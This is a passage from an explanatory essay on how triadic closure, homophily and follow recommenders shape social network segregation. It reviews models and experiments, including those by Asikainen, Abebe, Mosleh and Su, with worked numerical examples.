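which for small p is close to pk. With p = 0.001 and five mutual friends, for example, T is about 0.005. In the data, the first mutual friend made little difference in absolute terms, but the probability then rose faster than the model predicts, and it rose especially steeply beyond nine. The model doesn't fit shared classes either, but there the error runs the other way, with each class after the first adding less and less. As the notes suggest, two people who have sat through three classes together without becoming friends may have a reason.

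The steep rise in tie formation among students with many mutual friends may come from shared activities rather than from friends' effects reinforcing one another. Two students with ten friends in common probably belong to the same team, dormitory or laboratory, and the 2006 data omitted most of these foci. Kossinets and Watts also found that two students connected through a professor were less likely to form a tie than two connected through another student, and they suspected that the second pair might share some unrecorded activity.

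The 2006 study also supports parts of Granovetter's account. Triadic closure was more likely when both strangers had strong ties to their mutual acquaintance, and bridges were on average weaker than other ties. But the bridges did not remain bridges, or even stay weak, indefinitely, so any access to distant news they provide is temporary.

Kossinets and Watts (2009) found that about 60% of new ties formed by triadic closure and 30% by focal closure, with some ties counted as both. This strongly supports the first half of premise 2. The second half, that circles therefore stay closed, is less secure because about 40% of new ties joined people with no acquaintance in common, and a triangle can include people from different groups. *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily*, a 2026 simulation study, found that the effect of closure on segregation "is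 not straightforward".

### A disposition or a by-product?

Triadic closure could be common even if nobody cared about having mutual friends. If A is friends with both B and C, both probably resemble A because of homophily, and so probably resemble each other. B and C might then become friends because they are alike, even if neither knows that the other knows A. They might also become friends because spending time with A gives them repeated opportunities to meet. Either process would fill a network with triangles.

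In their 2009 e-mail study, Kossinets and Watts measured how similarity and opportunity interact by comparing pairs on six traits, including age, gender and field of study. Among all untied pairs, those who matched on all six were about 50 times as likely to form a tie as those who matched on none. Among pairs with a mutual acquaintance, the ratio was only about four. Among pairs who shared a focus, which the researchers inferred from how often the two received the same group e-mails, similarity made almost no difference. People who shared a focus were more alike on average, but they still varied enough that a preference for similar people could have been detected.

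Much of the effect of similarity came earlier, because highly similar pairs were also about 14 times as likely as highly dissimilar ones to acquire a mutual acquaintance. Kossinets and Watts had no data on race or economic status, and preferences for similarity on those traits may be stronger. They also could not tell whether a mutual acquaintance had any effect beyond the similarity and opportunities that came with it.

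*Tendencies toward triadic closure* (Mosleh, Eckles and Rand, 2025) reports an experiment on X that assigned ties at random. According to *The invisible handshake*, the researchers' summary of the study, they created bot accounts (A) that looked human and had them follow ordinary active users (B), some of whom followed back. They then found thousands of other users (C), each of whom followed one of the B users and had no other connection to the bots. Finally, a bot followed each C user, and the researchers recorded whether the C user followed it back.

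The researchers randomized what each C user would see on the bot's profile. In the open-triad group, the tie between the bot and the B user remained, so X displayed the B user as a mutual connection. In the main control group, the researchers had first broken that tie by briefly blocking and unblocking accounts, so the profile displayed no mutual connection. In other control conditions, a different bot with no tie to the B user at all followed the C user. Comparing the two kinds of control helps rule out breaking a tie, or some quirk of a particular bot, as the cause of the result.

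C users who could see a mutual connection were 35% more likely to follow the bot back. If 10% of the control group had done so, the figure for the open-triad group would have been 13.5%. Homophily cannot explain the difference, because random assignment made the groups alike on average. Opportunity cannot explain it either, since a bot followed every C user, and neither can incentive, since the B users did nothing to make introductions. Something close to trust is the only one of Easley and Kleinberg's three reasons left, and a single line on a profile was enough to prompt it. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that people are disposed to close open triangles as such, though much less strongly than observational studies would suggest.

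The effect was larger when the C user had interacted more with the B user, as Granovetter's theory predicts for strong ties. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers could not assign past interaction at random, and people who interact more may also pay more attention to who follows whom.

Following back a stranger takes almost no effort, so the 35% figure may not carry over to friendships, or even to follows that a person initiates. The experiment also held constant whether a person comes across the account at all, which is what varies most in ordinary use. *Emergent structures of attention on social media are driven by amplification and triad transitivity* (2025), by Smith, Jonathan Green, Brooke Foucault Welles and David Lazer, addresses this gap and finds that amplifying somebody's content on Twitter causes triads to close. When a friend reshares someone's posts, the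 friend's followers see them, and some go on to follow that person. The study calls the friend who reshares an "attention broker".

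## Does triadic closure strengthen or weaken homophily?

Two teams of researchers have modeled triadic closure mathematically and reached opposite conclusions about whether it strengthens or weakens homophily. Premise 2 of the filter bubble argument is that new ties form among friends of friends, so circles stay closed. This inference seems sound because people whose friends mostly come from their own group will mostly meet others from that group through them.

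Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues found that triadic closure amplifies homophily (*Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, 2018). But Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues found that it "alleviates segregation" (*On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, 2022). The two models share most of their arithmetic, so we can find exactly where they differ.

### A model in which closure amplifies homophily

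In the model of Asikainen and colleagues, a fixed number of people belong to two groups and keep replacing old ties with new ones. Each step runs as follows:

1. The simulation picks a person at random.
2. With probability c, that person meets a friend of a friend. Otherwise they meet somebody drawn at random from the whole population.
3. The person accepts a candidate from their own group with probability s and a candidate from the other group with probability 1 − s.
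4. If the person accepts, they form the new tie and drop one of their old ties at random.

The parameter c controls how many meetings come from triadic closure, and s controls choice homophily. At s = 0.5 people have no preference between groups, and at s = 0.7 they accept members of their own group 7/3 times as often as members of the other.

Suppose the groups are equal in size and have the same s. Let T be the fraction of ties that stay within a group, so that the cross-group share is 1 − T. A random candidate comes from the person's own group half the time. A friend of a friend comes from the person's own group if both steps stay within a group, which has probability T², or if both steps cross, which has probability (1 − T)². The overall probability M that a candidate comes from the person's own group is

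M = c(T² + (1 − T)²) + (1 − c)/2.

The person meets and accepts someone from their own group with probability Ms, and someone from the other group with probability (1 − M)(1 − s). Because each new tie replaces a random old one, T stops changing when the new ties have the same mix as the old ones:

T = Ms / (Ms + (1 − M)(1 − s)).

With s = 0.7 and no closure (c = 0), M is 0.5 and T is 0.70. With c = 0.5, T settles at 0.75. At that value, T² + (1 − T)² is 0.625, so M is 0.5625 and the right-hand side is 0.394/0.525, which is again 0.75. With c = 0.8, T settles at about 0.83. Raising c from 0 to 0.8 therefore lowers the cross-group share, 1 − T, from 0.30 to about 0.17 without changing anyone's preference.

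The fall comes from a feedback loop. A mild preference tilts people's ties towards their own group, which makes their friends' friends more similar to them. They then apply the same preference when choosing new ties from this already one-sided pool. *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025), which uses the model to build networks for simulations of opinion, calls the combination of closure and preference a "homophily amplifier".

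If people meet only friends of friends (c = 1), the groups separate completely once s reaches 2/3, when people accept members of their own group just twice as often as members of the other. Asikainen and colleagues compare this tipping point with the one in Schelling's model of residential segregation.

When closure is very common (c = 0.9) and the preference is mild (s between 0.56 and 0.70), the model can also produce a lopsided result. One group becomes a core whose members connect mostly with each other, while members of the other group connect largely to the core. If the groups are the same size, chance can decide which becomes the core. The core takes hundreds of rounds of rewiring to form, whereas ordinary amplification takes only a few. The outcome can also depend on the network's starting state, and Asikainen and colleagues conclude that attempts to reduce segregation should come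 early.

### Estimating the preference behind observed homophily

The formula for T can also be written in odds:

T/(1 − T) = M/(1 − M) × s/(1 − s).

The odds that a tie is within a group equal the odds of meeting someone from that group, multiplied by the strength of the preference for them. A researcher who measures T and assumes a value of c can therefore work out s. Asikainen and colleagues did this for five kinds of network, solving for each group separately to allow for unequal group sizes.

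Their main Facebook network consists of 14,086 students in the two largest classes at the University of Pennsylvania in 2005, grouped by graduation year. About 71% of the smaller class's friendships and 77% of the larger one's were within the class. Their political network consists of 1,224 American blogs from the same year, divided into liberal and conservative, and about 90% of its links connect blogs on the same side.

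| Network | Group | Estimated s with no closure (c = 0) | Estimated s with only closure (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Smaller class | 0.734 | 0.649 |
| Facebook | Larger class | 0.748 | 0.633 |
| Political blogs | Smaller side | 0.909 | 0.665 |
| Political blogs | Larger side | 0.902 | 0.664 |

The natural way to compare these estimates is by their distance from 0.5, the value for no preference. On that scale, assuming that all meetings come from closure cuts the bloggers' estimated preference by about 60%. It cuts the Facebook classes' by 36% and 46%. (The paper's text gives around 60% for both networks, but its own Facebook estimates are lower.)

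These figures are upper limits, and the one for blogs comes largely from the model's ceiling on s. If c = 1, any s above 2/3 eventually removes every cross-group tie, so the estimate for a network that still has some must be roughly 2/3 or less, however segregated the network is. With c = 0.5, the symmetric formula gives an s of about 0.83 for the blogs, which cuts the estimated preference by only a fifth. A single snapshot of the network cannot show which value of c is right.

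The estimates also assume that the network has settled into a stable state and that no other mechanism is at work. They treat group membership as fixed, which is reasonable for graduation year but less so for political affiliation. The model also assumes that people drop links without regard to group. If bloggers were more likely to remove links to the other side, this would appear in the estimates as a preference in forming links.

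Closure does not always make preferences look stronger than they are. In data from the music site Last.fm, women's estimated preference falls from 0.621 to 0.588 when c goes from 0 to 1, but men's rises slightly, from 0.540 to 0.550. Women made up 32% of that network, so men's friends of friends included a smaller share of men than the network as a whole.

Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2024), in *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities*, found that closure matters much less for such estimates. Their method holds each group's total number of ties fixed and counts the ways of arranging them that give each possible number of cross-group ties. It then finds the strength of preference that makes the observed number most likely. On artificial networks with a known preference, the method recovered that preference well, and adding triadic closure changed the result only slightly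 in homophilous networks. Their networks grew by adding people, whereas Asikainen and colleagues modelled rewiring within a fixed population, so the size of the correction may depend on how the network is assumed to have formed.

### Closing a single wedge

Abebe and colleagues begin with a simpler experiment. They take a finished network, pick a wedge at random, add the missing tie, and check whether the share of cross-group ties has risen.

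Suppose again that the groups are equal, and that the network is sparse, meaning that only a tiny fraction of possible ties exist. Call the cross-group share f. A friend of a friend belongs to the other group if exactly one of the two steps crosses, which can happen in two ways, so the probability is

f(1 − f) + (1 − f)f = 2f(1 − f).

This is just 1 minus the expression T² + (1 − T)² from the rewiring model, since f = 1 − T.

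At f = 0.2, a new tie crosses between groups with probability 0.32. Most new ties therefore stay within a group, as premise 2 suggests, but a larger share of them cross between groups than of the old ties. If a network has 1,000 ties, 200 of them cross-group, closing 100 wedges adds about 32 cross-group ties. The cross-group share rises from 0.2 to 232/1,100, or about 0.21.

The same holds for any homophilous network of this kind, because 2f(1 − f) is greater than f whenever f is between 0 and 0.5. The informal argument for premise 2 leaves out a person's friends from the other group. These friends are few, but most of their own friends are also from the other group, and closure makes those people available as new friends.

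Abebe and colleagues prove a more general version using the stochastic block model, a standard random network in which two people are tied with probability p if they belong to the same group and q if they do not. Homophily means that p is greater than q. Closing a random wedge raises the cross-group share if the ratio of cross-group to same-group wedges is higher than the ratio of cross-group to same-group ties. They calculate the expected number of each type of wedge and tie and show that, in large networks, the wedge ratio is higher exactly when p is greater than q. The result holds for any number of groups, even if they differ in size.

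They explain the result by noting that two similar people with a mutual friend are probably connected already, so the pairs still unconnected tend to be dissimilar. This matters in dense networks. If 80% of same-group pairs and 20% of cross-group pairs are tied, as might happen in a small school, f is still 0.2, but a random wedge joins people from different groups with probability 0.65 instead of 0.32. On a large platform, almost all pairs are unconnected, so the probability is close to 2f(1 − f).

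Adding a tie between two random people increases integration more than closing a wedge does. In a sparse network with two equal groups, a random new tie has a 0.5 probability of crossing groups, so adding 100 of them would raise the cross-group share in the example to 250/1,100, or 0.23. Abebe and colleagues therefore distinguish closure's absolute effect, measured against the network before the tie was added, from its relative effect, measured against adding some other tie. In a homophilous block model, closure's absolute effect on integration is positive, but its effect relative to a random tie is negative.

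### Where the two results part

The remaining difference is whether people apply their preference for similar others to friends of friends. Suppose that f is 0.2 and that people who do have a preference accept their own group four times as often as the other (s = 0.8). A new tie then crosses between groups with these probabilities:

| | Candidate is a random stranger | Candidate is a friend of a friend |
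|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Preference, s = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

In both rows, meeting a friend of a friend leads to fewer cross-group ties than meeting a stranger. The amplification result comes from the bottom row, where closure lowers the share of cross-group ties from 0.20 to 0.11. The integration result comes from comparing 0.32 with the 0.20 already in the network. Premise 2 is right if people choose among friends of friends as they choose among strangers, and wrong if they befriend friends of friends regardless of group.

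Abebe and colleagues argue that the rewiring model builds extra homophily into closure itself. In their view, triadic closure should refer only to the effect of having a mutual friend, whatever group anyone belongs to. They changed the model so that people accept half of all friends of friends from either group, and still prefer their own group among strangers. The fixed point becomes

T = (1 − c)s + c(T² + (1 − T)²).

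With s = 0.7, T is 0.70 without closure. It now falls to 0.61 at c = 0.5 and 0.54 at c = 0.8, whereas in the original model it rose to 0.75 and 0.83. Even if people reject every stranger from the other group, enough closure keeps the cross-group share above zero, provided the network starts with some cross-group ties.

Their definition is better for isolating what a mutual friend contributes. But premise 2 is about the ties people end up with, and if someone declines to follow an account because of its politics, that account is missing from their feed whichever mechanism is held responsible. The important quantity is therefore the strength of the preference for similar accounts when a triad closes.

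Closure leaves a network's mix unchanged if people accept friends of friends from their own group 2T²/(T² + (1 − T)²) times as often as those from the other group. Closure increases segregation if the actual ratio is higher and reduces it if the ratio is lower. The break-even ratio is about 1.9 at T = 0.8 and never exceeds 2, which is why complete separation begins at s = 2/3 when people meet only friends of friends.

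The choice of baseline matters. Hardly anybody picks accounts to follow at random, so Abebe and colleagues also compare closure with adding a random tie that favours pairs from the same group by some factor. In the sparse example with f = 0.2, unbiased closure produces more mixing than such a tie if the factor is above about 2.1. The factor may well be higher than that for people who find accounts by searching for their own interests or party, but probably not for people who would otherwise have met strangers at a large, mixed event.

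### Evidence on the closing step

The best evidence that the preference weakens comes from Kossinets and Watts's study of university e-mail, in which the advantage of similar pairs was about 50-fold without a mutual acquaintance and about fourfold with one. Spread evenly over the six traits compared, a fourfold advantage is about 1.3 per trait, well below the break-even ratio of 1.9. This calculation is crude because the traits surely did not count equally. It also leaves out politics, where the preference could be much stronger.

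Evidence from scientific networks points the other way. *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily* fits several versions of a growth model to fifty years of collaboration and citation networks in physics and computer science, with gender as the group. In the best-fitting version, homophily and a preference for well-connected people influence the choice among friends of friends as well as among strangers.

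The study simulated networks of 5,000 people, 20% of them in a minority, in which each newcomer formed three ties. Unbiased closure reduced segregation, as Abebe and colleagues predict. With biased closure, where the preference also applied to friends of friends, segregation stayed about the same regardless of the amount of closure, which the researchers call surprising.

One possible explanation is that newcomers in this model must choose a friend from a small pool. If all of a newcomer's friends' friends belong to the same group, a preference makes no difference. In the rewiring model, a person can refuse a candidate and wait for another, so the preference always has its full effect. Following accounts on a platform is closer to the rewiring model in this respect, because users can ignore suggestions. But following a new account doesn't require unfollowing an old one, so follow networks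 grow, as in the newer model.

### Closure in a growing network

Abebe and colleagues also tested closure in a growing network, using a model that the economists Matthew Jackson and Brian Rogers introduced in 2007. Newcomers arrive one at a time. Each newcomer first links to N_S people from their own group and N_D people from other groups. The newcomer then links to N_F of those people's contacts, reaching a fraction α of them through friends from the newcomer's own group.

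With two groups, the long-run cross-group share F has a simple derivation. A contact reached through a friend from the newcomer's own group belongs to the other group with probability F. A contact reached through a friend from the other group does so with probability 1 − F. The newcomer's total number of cross-group ties is therefore

(N_S + N_D + N_F)F = N_D + N_F(αF + (1 − α)(1 − F)),

and solving for F gives

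F = (N_D + (1 − α)N_F) / (N_S + N_D + 2(1 − α)N_F).

Suppose every newcomer forms ten ties. If they choose eight from their own group and two from the other, and add no friends of friends, F is 0.2. If they instead choose four and one, then add five friends of friends with α = 0.8, F rises to 2/7, or about 0.29. The number of ties and the four-to-one preference in the first phase are unchanged, so closure causes the rise. If α is 1, F is 0.2 again, because the newcomer never meets anyone through friends from the other group.

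Closure therefore has a positive relative effect in this model but a negative one in the block model, because the baseline is different. Here closure replaces some of the newcomer's own homophilous choices, whereas in the block model it replaced a tie between two random people. The growth model also assumes that newcomers ignore group when picking among a given friend's contacts, so it treats closure as unbiased, which is the point in dispute.

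Closure also makes a newcomer's first ties matter more, because later arrivals find people through them. Abebe and colleagues model a temporary change in the mix of first ties, such as when a university assigns dormitories or a platform suggests friends to new members. Once the change stops, its effect on the cross-group share fades as the network grows, but closure slows the fading. With the numbers above, about a fifth of the initial effect is left when the network has grown tenfold, compared with a tenth without closure.

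They then fitted the model to more than 1.5 million academic papers published from 2015 to 2020 and the more than 4.7 million citations among them. Each paper is a node, its main field of study is its group, and its citations are one-way ties. Citations suit the model because papers arrive in order, citations never disappear, and researchers often find papers through other papers' reference lists. The researchers sorted the major fields into six clusters and estimated the parameters for each. The observed cross-group share approached the predicted long-run value over the period in every cluster except artificial intelligence, the largest, with 1.2 million papers.

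When they set N_F to zero in the fitted formula, they found that closure accounted for only 3–5% of integration. If a cluster's cross-group share were 0.40, closure would contribute at most 0.02 of it. The direction of the effect supports their theory, but the fitted model already assumes that closure ignores group, so the agreement is weak evidence for that assumption. Papers also usually cite another field because their subject requires it, and people choosing whom to follow are under less pressure of that kind.

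### Telling closure from homophily in a single snapshot

Homophily and triadic closure both produce triangles and tight clusters. *Disentangling homophily, community structure and triadic closure in networks* (Peixoto, 2021) presents a method for separating the two using only a single snapshot of a network, without dates or information about the people in it.

The method assumes that a network forms in two stages. In the first, people belong to hidden groups, and the number of ties between any two groups follows a fixed pattern, as in the block model. In the second, each person's unconnected friends become connected with a probability that differs from person to person. New triangles can lead to further triangles over several generations. The method then uses the finished network to estimate how likely each tie is to have formed in each stage.

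Many combinations of groups and closures could produce the same network. Peixoto chooses between them by description length, the amount of information needed to specify both the model and the network. An extra group or closure tie is justified only if it shortens the description of the rest of the network by more than it adds. Without some such assumption about how ties form, a single snapshot would not be enough to choose between the combinations.

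He first tested the method on an artificial network of 100 people with 94 random ties and no groups at all, to which he added closure ties. A standard block model found five communities. The new method found one, and for the most part correctly identified which ties came from closure. Applied to real networks, it gave varied results:

- **Students cooperating on homework.** The standard model found nine communities in a course at Ben-Gurion University, and the new method found one. The students seem to have worked with their partners' partners, with no sign of underlying groups.
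- **High school friendships.** The number of groups fell from 26 to 9, and those that remained largely matched school grades. One apparent clique of eighth-graders consisted entirely of the friends of a single student.
- **Collaborations among network scientists.** The number fell from 27 to 3. When several researchers write a paper together, they all become connected, which creates many triangles.
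- **American college football games.** Both methods found the same 11 groups, which closely match the conferences the teams play in. The network is full of triangles, but the conferences alone account for them.

So a follow network can have clusters even if people did not sort themselves by similarity, and triangles even if there was no triadic closure. When Peixoto hid 5% of the ties in several networks, a model combining block structure with triadic closure usually predicted them better than the block model alone, which suggests that the closure it detects is not just an artefact of fitting.

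These findings do not contradict the result that unbiased closure raises the cross-group share, since a closely connected set of friends can include members of both groups.

The method can't show whether people prefer their own group when they connect with friends of friends, because in Peixoto's model any two friends of the same person are equally likely to connect, regardless of group. Testing for that preference would require a record of the friends of friends each person came across, including those they turned down. A social media platform has such a record for every account it suggests.

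## Recommending accounts to follow

The models of network formation apply most directly to account recommenders. Each suggestion is a possible new edge in the follow network, and the software chooses suggestions on much the same grounds as the people in the models choose links. Suggesting a friend of a friend is triadic closure, and suggesting somebody with similar interests is homophily. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that, by some estimates, more than half of the links on social networks come from such suggestions.

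### Scoring candidates

The methods behind these suggestions come from research on link prediction, the problem of predicting which unconnected pairs in a network will connect next. *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2004) compares ways of scoring and ranking these pairs. The simplest score is the number of neighbours the two have in common. Each common neighbour is the middle of a wedge that the new tie would close, so ranking by this score uses triadic closure to predict new ties.

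Two other scores adjust the count of common neighbours. Jaccard's coefficient divides it by the number of people who are neighbours of either person, which lowers the scores of people with many neighbours. The Adamic/Adar score weights each common neighbour by 1/log(n), where n is that person's number of neighbours, so a mutual friend with 10 friends counts three times as much as one with 1,000.

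Homophily can also be scored, as *Who Should I Follow?* (Brzozowski and Romero, 2011) does using the interests that people list on their profiles. The score is twice the number of interests two people share, divided by the total number on their two lists, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

Suppose that the person with eight ties in their own group and two in the other lists four interests, and that the software is considering three candidates:

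| Candidate | Group | Friends | Mutual friends | Jaccard score | Interests listed | Interests shared | Interest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Own | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 10 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Hassan | Other | 12 | 4 | 0.22 | 6 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Lena | Own | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

Counting mutual friends ranks Grace first, Jaccard's coefficient ranks Hassan first, and interest matching ranks Lena first. Accepting Hassan would raise the cross-group share of the person's ties from 0.20 to 0.27, while accepting Grace or Lena would lower it to 0.18. None of the scores uses group membership, but the choice of score determines whether the share rises or falls.

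Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tested their scores on physicists in five fields, using papers from 1994 to 1996 to predict who would write together for the first time between 1997 and 1999. Predictions based on the number of common co-authors were right 18 to 47 times as often as random guesses. But random guesses were right less than 0.5% of the time, so only about 6% to 9% of the co-author predictions were right.

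Two of their other results matter more for the filter bubble argument. First, between 71% and 83% of the new collaborations joined physicists who had no co-author in common, so a recommender that looked only among friends of friends would have missed most of them. Second, the advantage over guessing depended on how varied the population was. It was about 6-fold among theoretical computer scientists at two conferences and 147-fold in Citeseer, a much broader database of papers. In a varied population, mutual contacts indicate which field somebody works in. The users of a large platform are very varied, so counting mutual friends there will probably sort people by group to some extent, even if the software has no data on groups.

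### Twitter's "Who To Follow"

Twitter launched its account recommender, "Who To Follow", on 30 July 2010 and extended it to all users within about a week. It typically showed three suggestions at a time next to the timeline. Many were friends of friends, and for these Twitter named one or more of the mutual contacts. Given what Mosleh and colleagues found about visible mutual connections, this probably made users more likely to follow the suggested accounts.

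The abrupt launch gave researchers a natural experiment, an event whose timing has little to do with anything else that might affect the outcome. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) compared the four weeks before the rollout with the four weeks after. New follows on Twitter rose 22%, from 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million.

The recommender also slightly increased triadic closure, raising the share of new follows that closed at least one triangle from 72% to 75%. Closure was already too common to rise much. If suggestions added 20 follows to every 100, and all 20 closed a triangle, the share would be only 92 in 120, or about 77%. The median number of triangles that a new follow closed rose more, from five to seven, because the software favoured candidates with many mutual contacts.

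The biggest gains went to accounts already popular. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained followers 50% faster than before, while those with fewer than 10,000 gained them roughly 15% faster. Su and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a simplified recommender that takes two random steps along the follow network and suggests the account it lands on. In a random network with given follower counts, the chance of landing on an account is very close to its follower count divided by all the follows in the network. An account with 10,000 followers in a network of a million follows would get about 1% of the suggestions.

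On its own, this would raise everyone's follower count by the same percentage. But popular accounts were growing more slowly to begin with. Those with more than a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day before the launch, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3%. If suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to both, the first rate rises by half and the second by only a sixth. Users were also more than three times as likely as average to act on a suggestion if it was for one of the most popular accounts. (That figure comes from October 2015, since the 2010 records no longer existed.)

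This evidence does not fit premise 2 well. The recommender did close more triangles, but the share of new follows that went to accounts with more than 10,000 followers also rose, from 25% to 29%. Two friends who both follow a pop star need not have much else in common. If everybody's suggestions lead to the same celebrities, people's sources become more alike, whereas Pariser described a universe unique to each person. Su and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hosanagar and colleagues in which recommenders increased what people had in common.

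Su and colleagues did not measure politics or any other group membership, so their data can't show whether the share of follows between groups rose or fell. Users might also have made some of the extra follows later without any suggestion.

### Which suggestions people accept

In the same month that Twitter launched its feature, Brzozowski and Romero tested a recommender on WaterCooler, HP's internal social network. Over 24 days, 227 employees used it and 110 of them followed 774 new people. They accepted 11.6% of the suggestions based on the network and 8.7% of those based on shared interests, or about 11% overall. Shared interests, a form of homophily, predicted follows less well, although the interests people list on their profiles may be a poor indication of what they post about.

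The HP data also show that people respond to suggestions differently from how they behave unprompted. Brzozowski and Romero examined 282,429 existing wedges. Where one employee followed two others, the first of the two went on to follow the second in only 0.5% of cases. But employees accepted 14.2% of suggestions that came through their own followers, and 9.8% of those that came through people they followed. So a recommender can close wedges that would probably have stayed open without it.

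IBM tested algorithms for recommending connections on its internal network, SocialBlue, showing each group of about 600 employees suggestions from a single algorithm. Zhang and colleagues, who review the study, report that the recommenders reduced group homophily. Employees accepted friend-of-friend suggestions at the highest rate, but the resulting ties had the least activity afterwards.

Opinions probably matter less in a workplace than on a public platform. *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants read other people's opinions and reasoning and chose whom to follow. They usually followed people who agreed with them, but less often when the software showed them a wider range of views.

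None of these experiments shows whether people favour friends of friends from their own political group strongly enough for closure to increase segregation.

In a more recent randomized experiment on Kwai, a short-video platform, *Social Media and Digital Collaboration* found that friend recommendation made people's personal networks larger, denser and more diverse, and that the effects accumulated over time. Premise 2 assumes that closed circles are narrow, but these networks became both more closed and more varied. Still, having varied contacts on a video app doesn't necessarily mean hearing varied opinions.

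*A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022) analyses five years of experiments in which LinkedIn used its "People You May Know" feature to vary how many weak ties more than 20 million people had. The results support Granovetter's theory that weak ties help people find jobs, although the relationship is not linear. The study concerns jobs, not opinions, but it shows that a platform can choose how far its suggestions reach beyond a person's close contacts, and that this choice affects life outside the platform.

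### How heavily to weight mutual friends

Even if people are equally likely to accept any suggestion, the ranking of suggestions can separate groups. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 20% of each person's connections are to the other group. Then 68% of two-step paths from a person end in their own group and 32% in the other, so a stranger from their own group has on average about 2.1 times as many mutual friends with them. If the software suggests strangers in proportion to their number of mutual friends, 32% of suggestions cross between groups. This falls to 18% if it uses the square of that number and 9% if it uses the cube. These figures rely on the simplifying assumption that every stranger in a group has the average number of mutual friends. Compared with the existing 20% share, the first rule mixes the groups and the other two separate them. The share would stay at 20%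 with a power of about 1.8.

Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, simulated account recommendations in a network where people's opinions change over time. Favouring candidates with many mutual friends produced tight-knit communities whose opinions could stay far apart. They call these "inadvertent echo chambers" because the people in the model were not trying to avoid disagreement. In a version where some people move towards outsiders' views and others react against them, connecting people with few mutual friends made opinions more moderate. In a summary for the University of Amsterdam, the researchers say that current platforms probably favour candidates with many mutual friends.

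Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, added homophily to the recommender. The probability that the software suggests one person to another is

P = ρH + (1 − ρ)S.

S, the structural part, is proportional to the number of mutual friends raised to the power η. H, the opinion part, is proportional to the distance between the two people's opinions raised to the power −β, so it is largest for people who nearly agree. Each part sums to 1 over all candidates. A little noise gives unlikely candidates a chance. The weight ρ ranges from 0, when only mutual friends count, to 1, when only opinions count.

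Suppose there are only two candidates. The first has four mutual friends with the person and an opinion 2 units away, and the second has one mutual friend and an opinion 0.5 units away. With η = β = 1 and no noise, S is 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, while H is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The first candidate's probability is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65 at ρ = 0.25, and 0.35 at ρ = 0.75.

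In each round of the simulation, everyone accepts one suggestion and drops one existing tie at random. Then everyone's opinion changes at the same time, moving 1% closer to neutral and shifting towards the side their friends favour on average, with a cap on the influence of extreme friends. If suggestions are random, everybody ends up on the same side, so any lasting division comes from the recommender.

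Both kinds of similarity divided the population once they were strong enough. The split came at a power of about 1 when opinions had the greater weight, but consensus lasted to higher powers when mutual friends did, which fits the break-even calculation above. Opinion matching usually left two separate groups of similar size, while matching by mutual friends left one large majority and many small communities cut off from it.

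*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026), which uses a different model of opinion change, also found that friend-of-a-friend connections broke the network into many pieces. In that model, these connections produced more polarization than letting people connect to anyone who agreed with them, whereas Dantas Franco and colleagues found the most polarization when people were matched by opinion.

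The most surprising result comes from combining a strong preference for similar opinions with a weak preference for mutual friends. With η below 1 and ρ between roughly 0.5 and 0.75, the network split into two camps that kept ties to each other and held more moderate views. At a lower ρ everyone ended up on one side, and at a higher ρ the camps drew apart and became more extreme. Triadic closure kept the network connected here, although it causes closed circles according to premise 2.

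However, part of the benefit may come from chance meetings rather than mutual friends. Opinions were least extreme with η below 0.4, and at η = 0.3 a candidate with eight mutual friends is less than twice as likely to be suggested as a candidate with one. That is not far from suggesting people at random.

### Networks that are already divided

The effect of a recommender also depends on the network it starts with. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2022) generated networks of 400 people and about 5,500 follows. They separately varied initial homophily, which is the chance that a person holds the prevailing opinion of their community, and how many follows stay inside communities. They ran each simulation with and without a recommender to measure what the recommender adds.

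Cinus and colleagues tested four recommenders. One used a version of Jaccard's coefficient. Two others, Personalized PageRank and SALSA, score accounts by following chains of ties outwards from a person. Twitter used SALSA for "Who To Follow". The fourth matched people by opinion. They also used two models of opinion change. In one, people move closer to anyone whose view is already near their own. In the other, people learn about a factual question by sharing evidence.

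The study measured echo chambers by the correlation between each person's opinion and the average opinion of the accounts that person follows. All four recommenders raised this correlation when homophily was high and the communities were not yet strongly separated. When the network was already divided into communities, Personalized PageRank and SALSA could lower it, apparently because they can suggest distant accounts. The opinion-matching recommender raised it overall.

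The increases could be small, and in this model they depended far more on whom people unfollowed than on whom the software suggested. In a homophilous network with hardly any division into communities, Personalized PageRank raised the correlation by 0.02 under one opinion model and 0.08 under the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. These runs assumed that anyone who accepted a suggestion unfollowed an existing account at random. When people instead tended to unfollow accounts they disagreed with, the increases were 0.42 and 0.76.

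The results also depend on the measure. Cinus and colleagues used a second one, based on how rarely a random walk through the network crosses from one side of the debate to the other. In networks with little homophily and little division, Personalized PageRank raised this measure by 0.13 while slightly lowering the correlation between people and the accounts they follow. So a recommender can make individual follows, which affect a person's feed more directly, a little more mixed while making the network as a whole more divided.

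Replacing even a small share of suggestions with accounts that held different opinions reversed both effects. The researchers acknowledge that people might be unlikely to accept such suggestions.

The effect of recommendations also depends on the recommender's design in real networks. Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021), in *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, simulated well-known recommenders on networks taken from Twitter and found that some could drive polarization and others could reduce it.

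### Effects that outlast the suggestions

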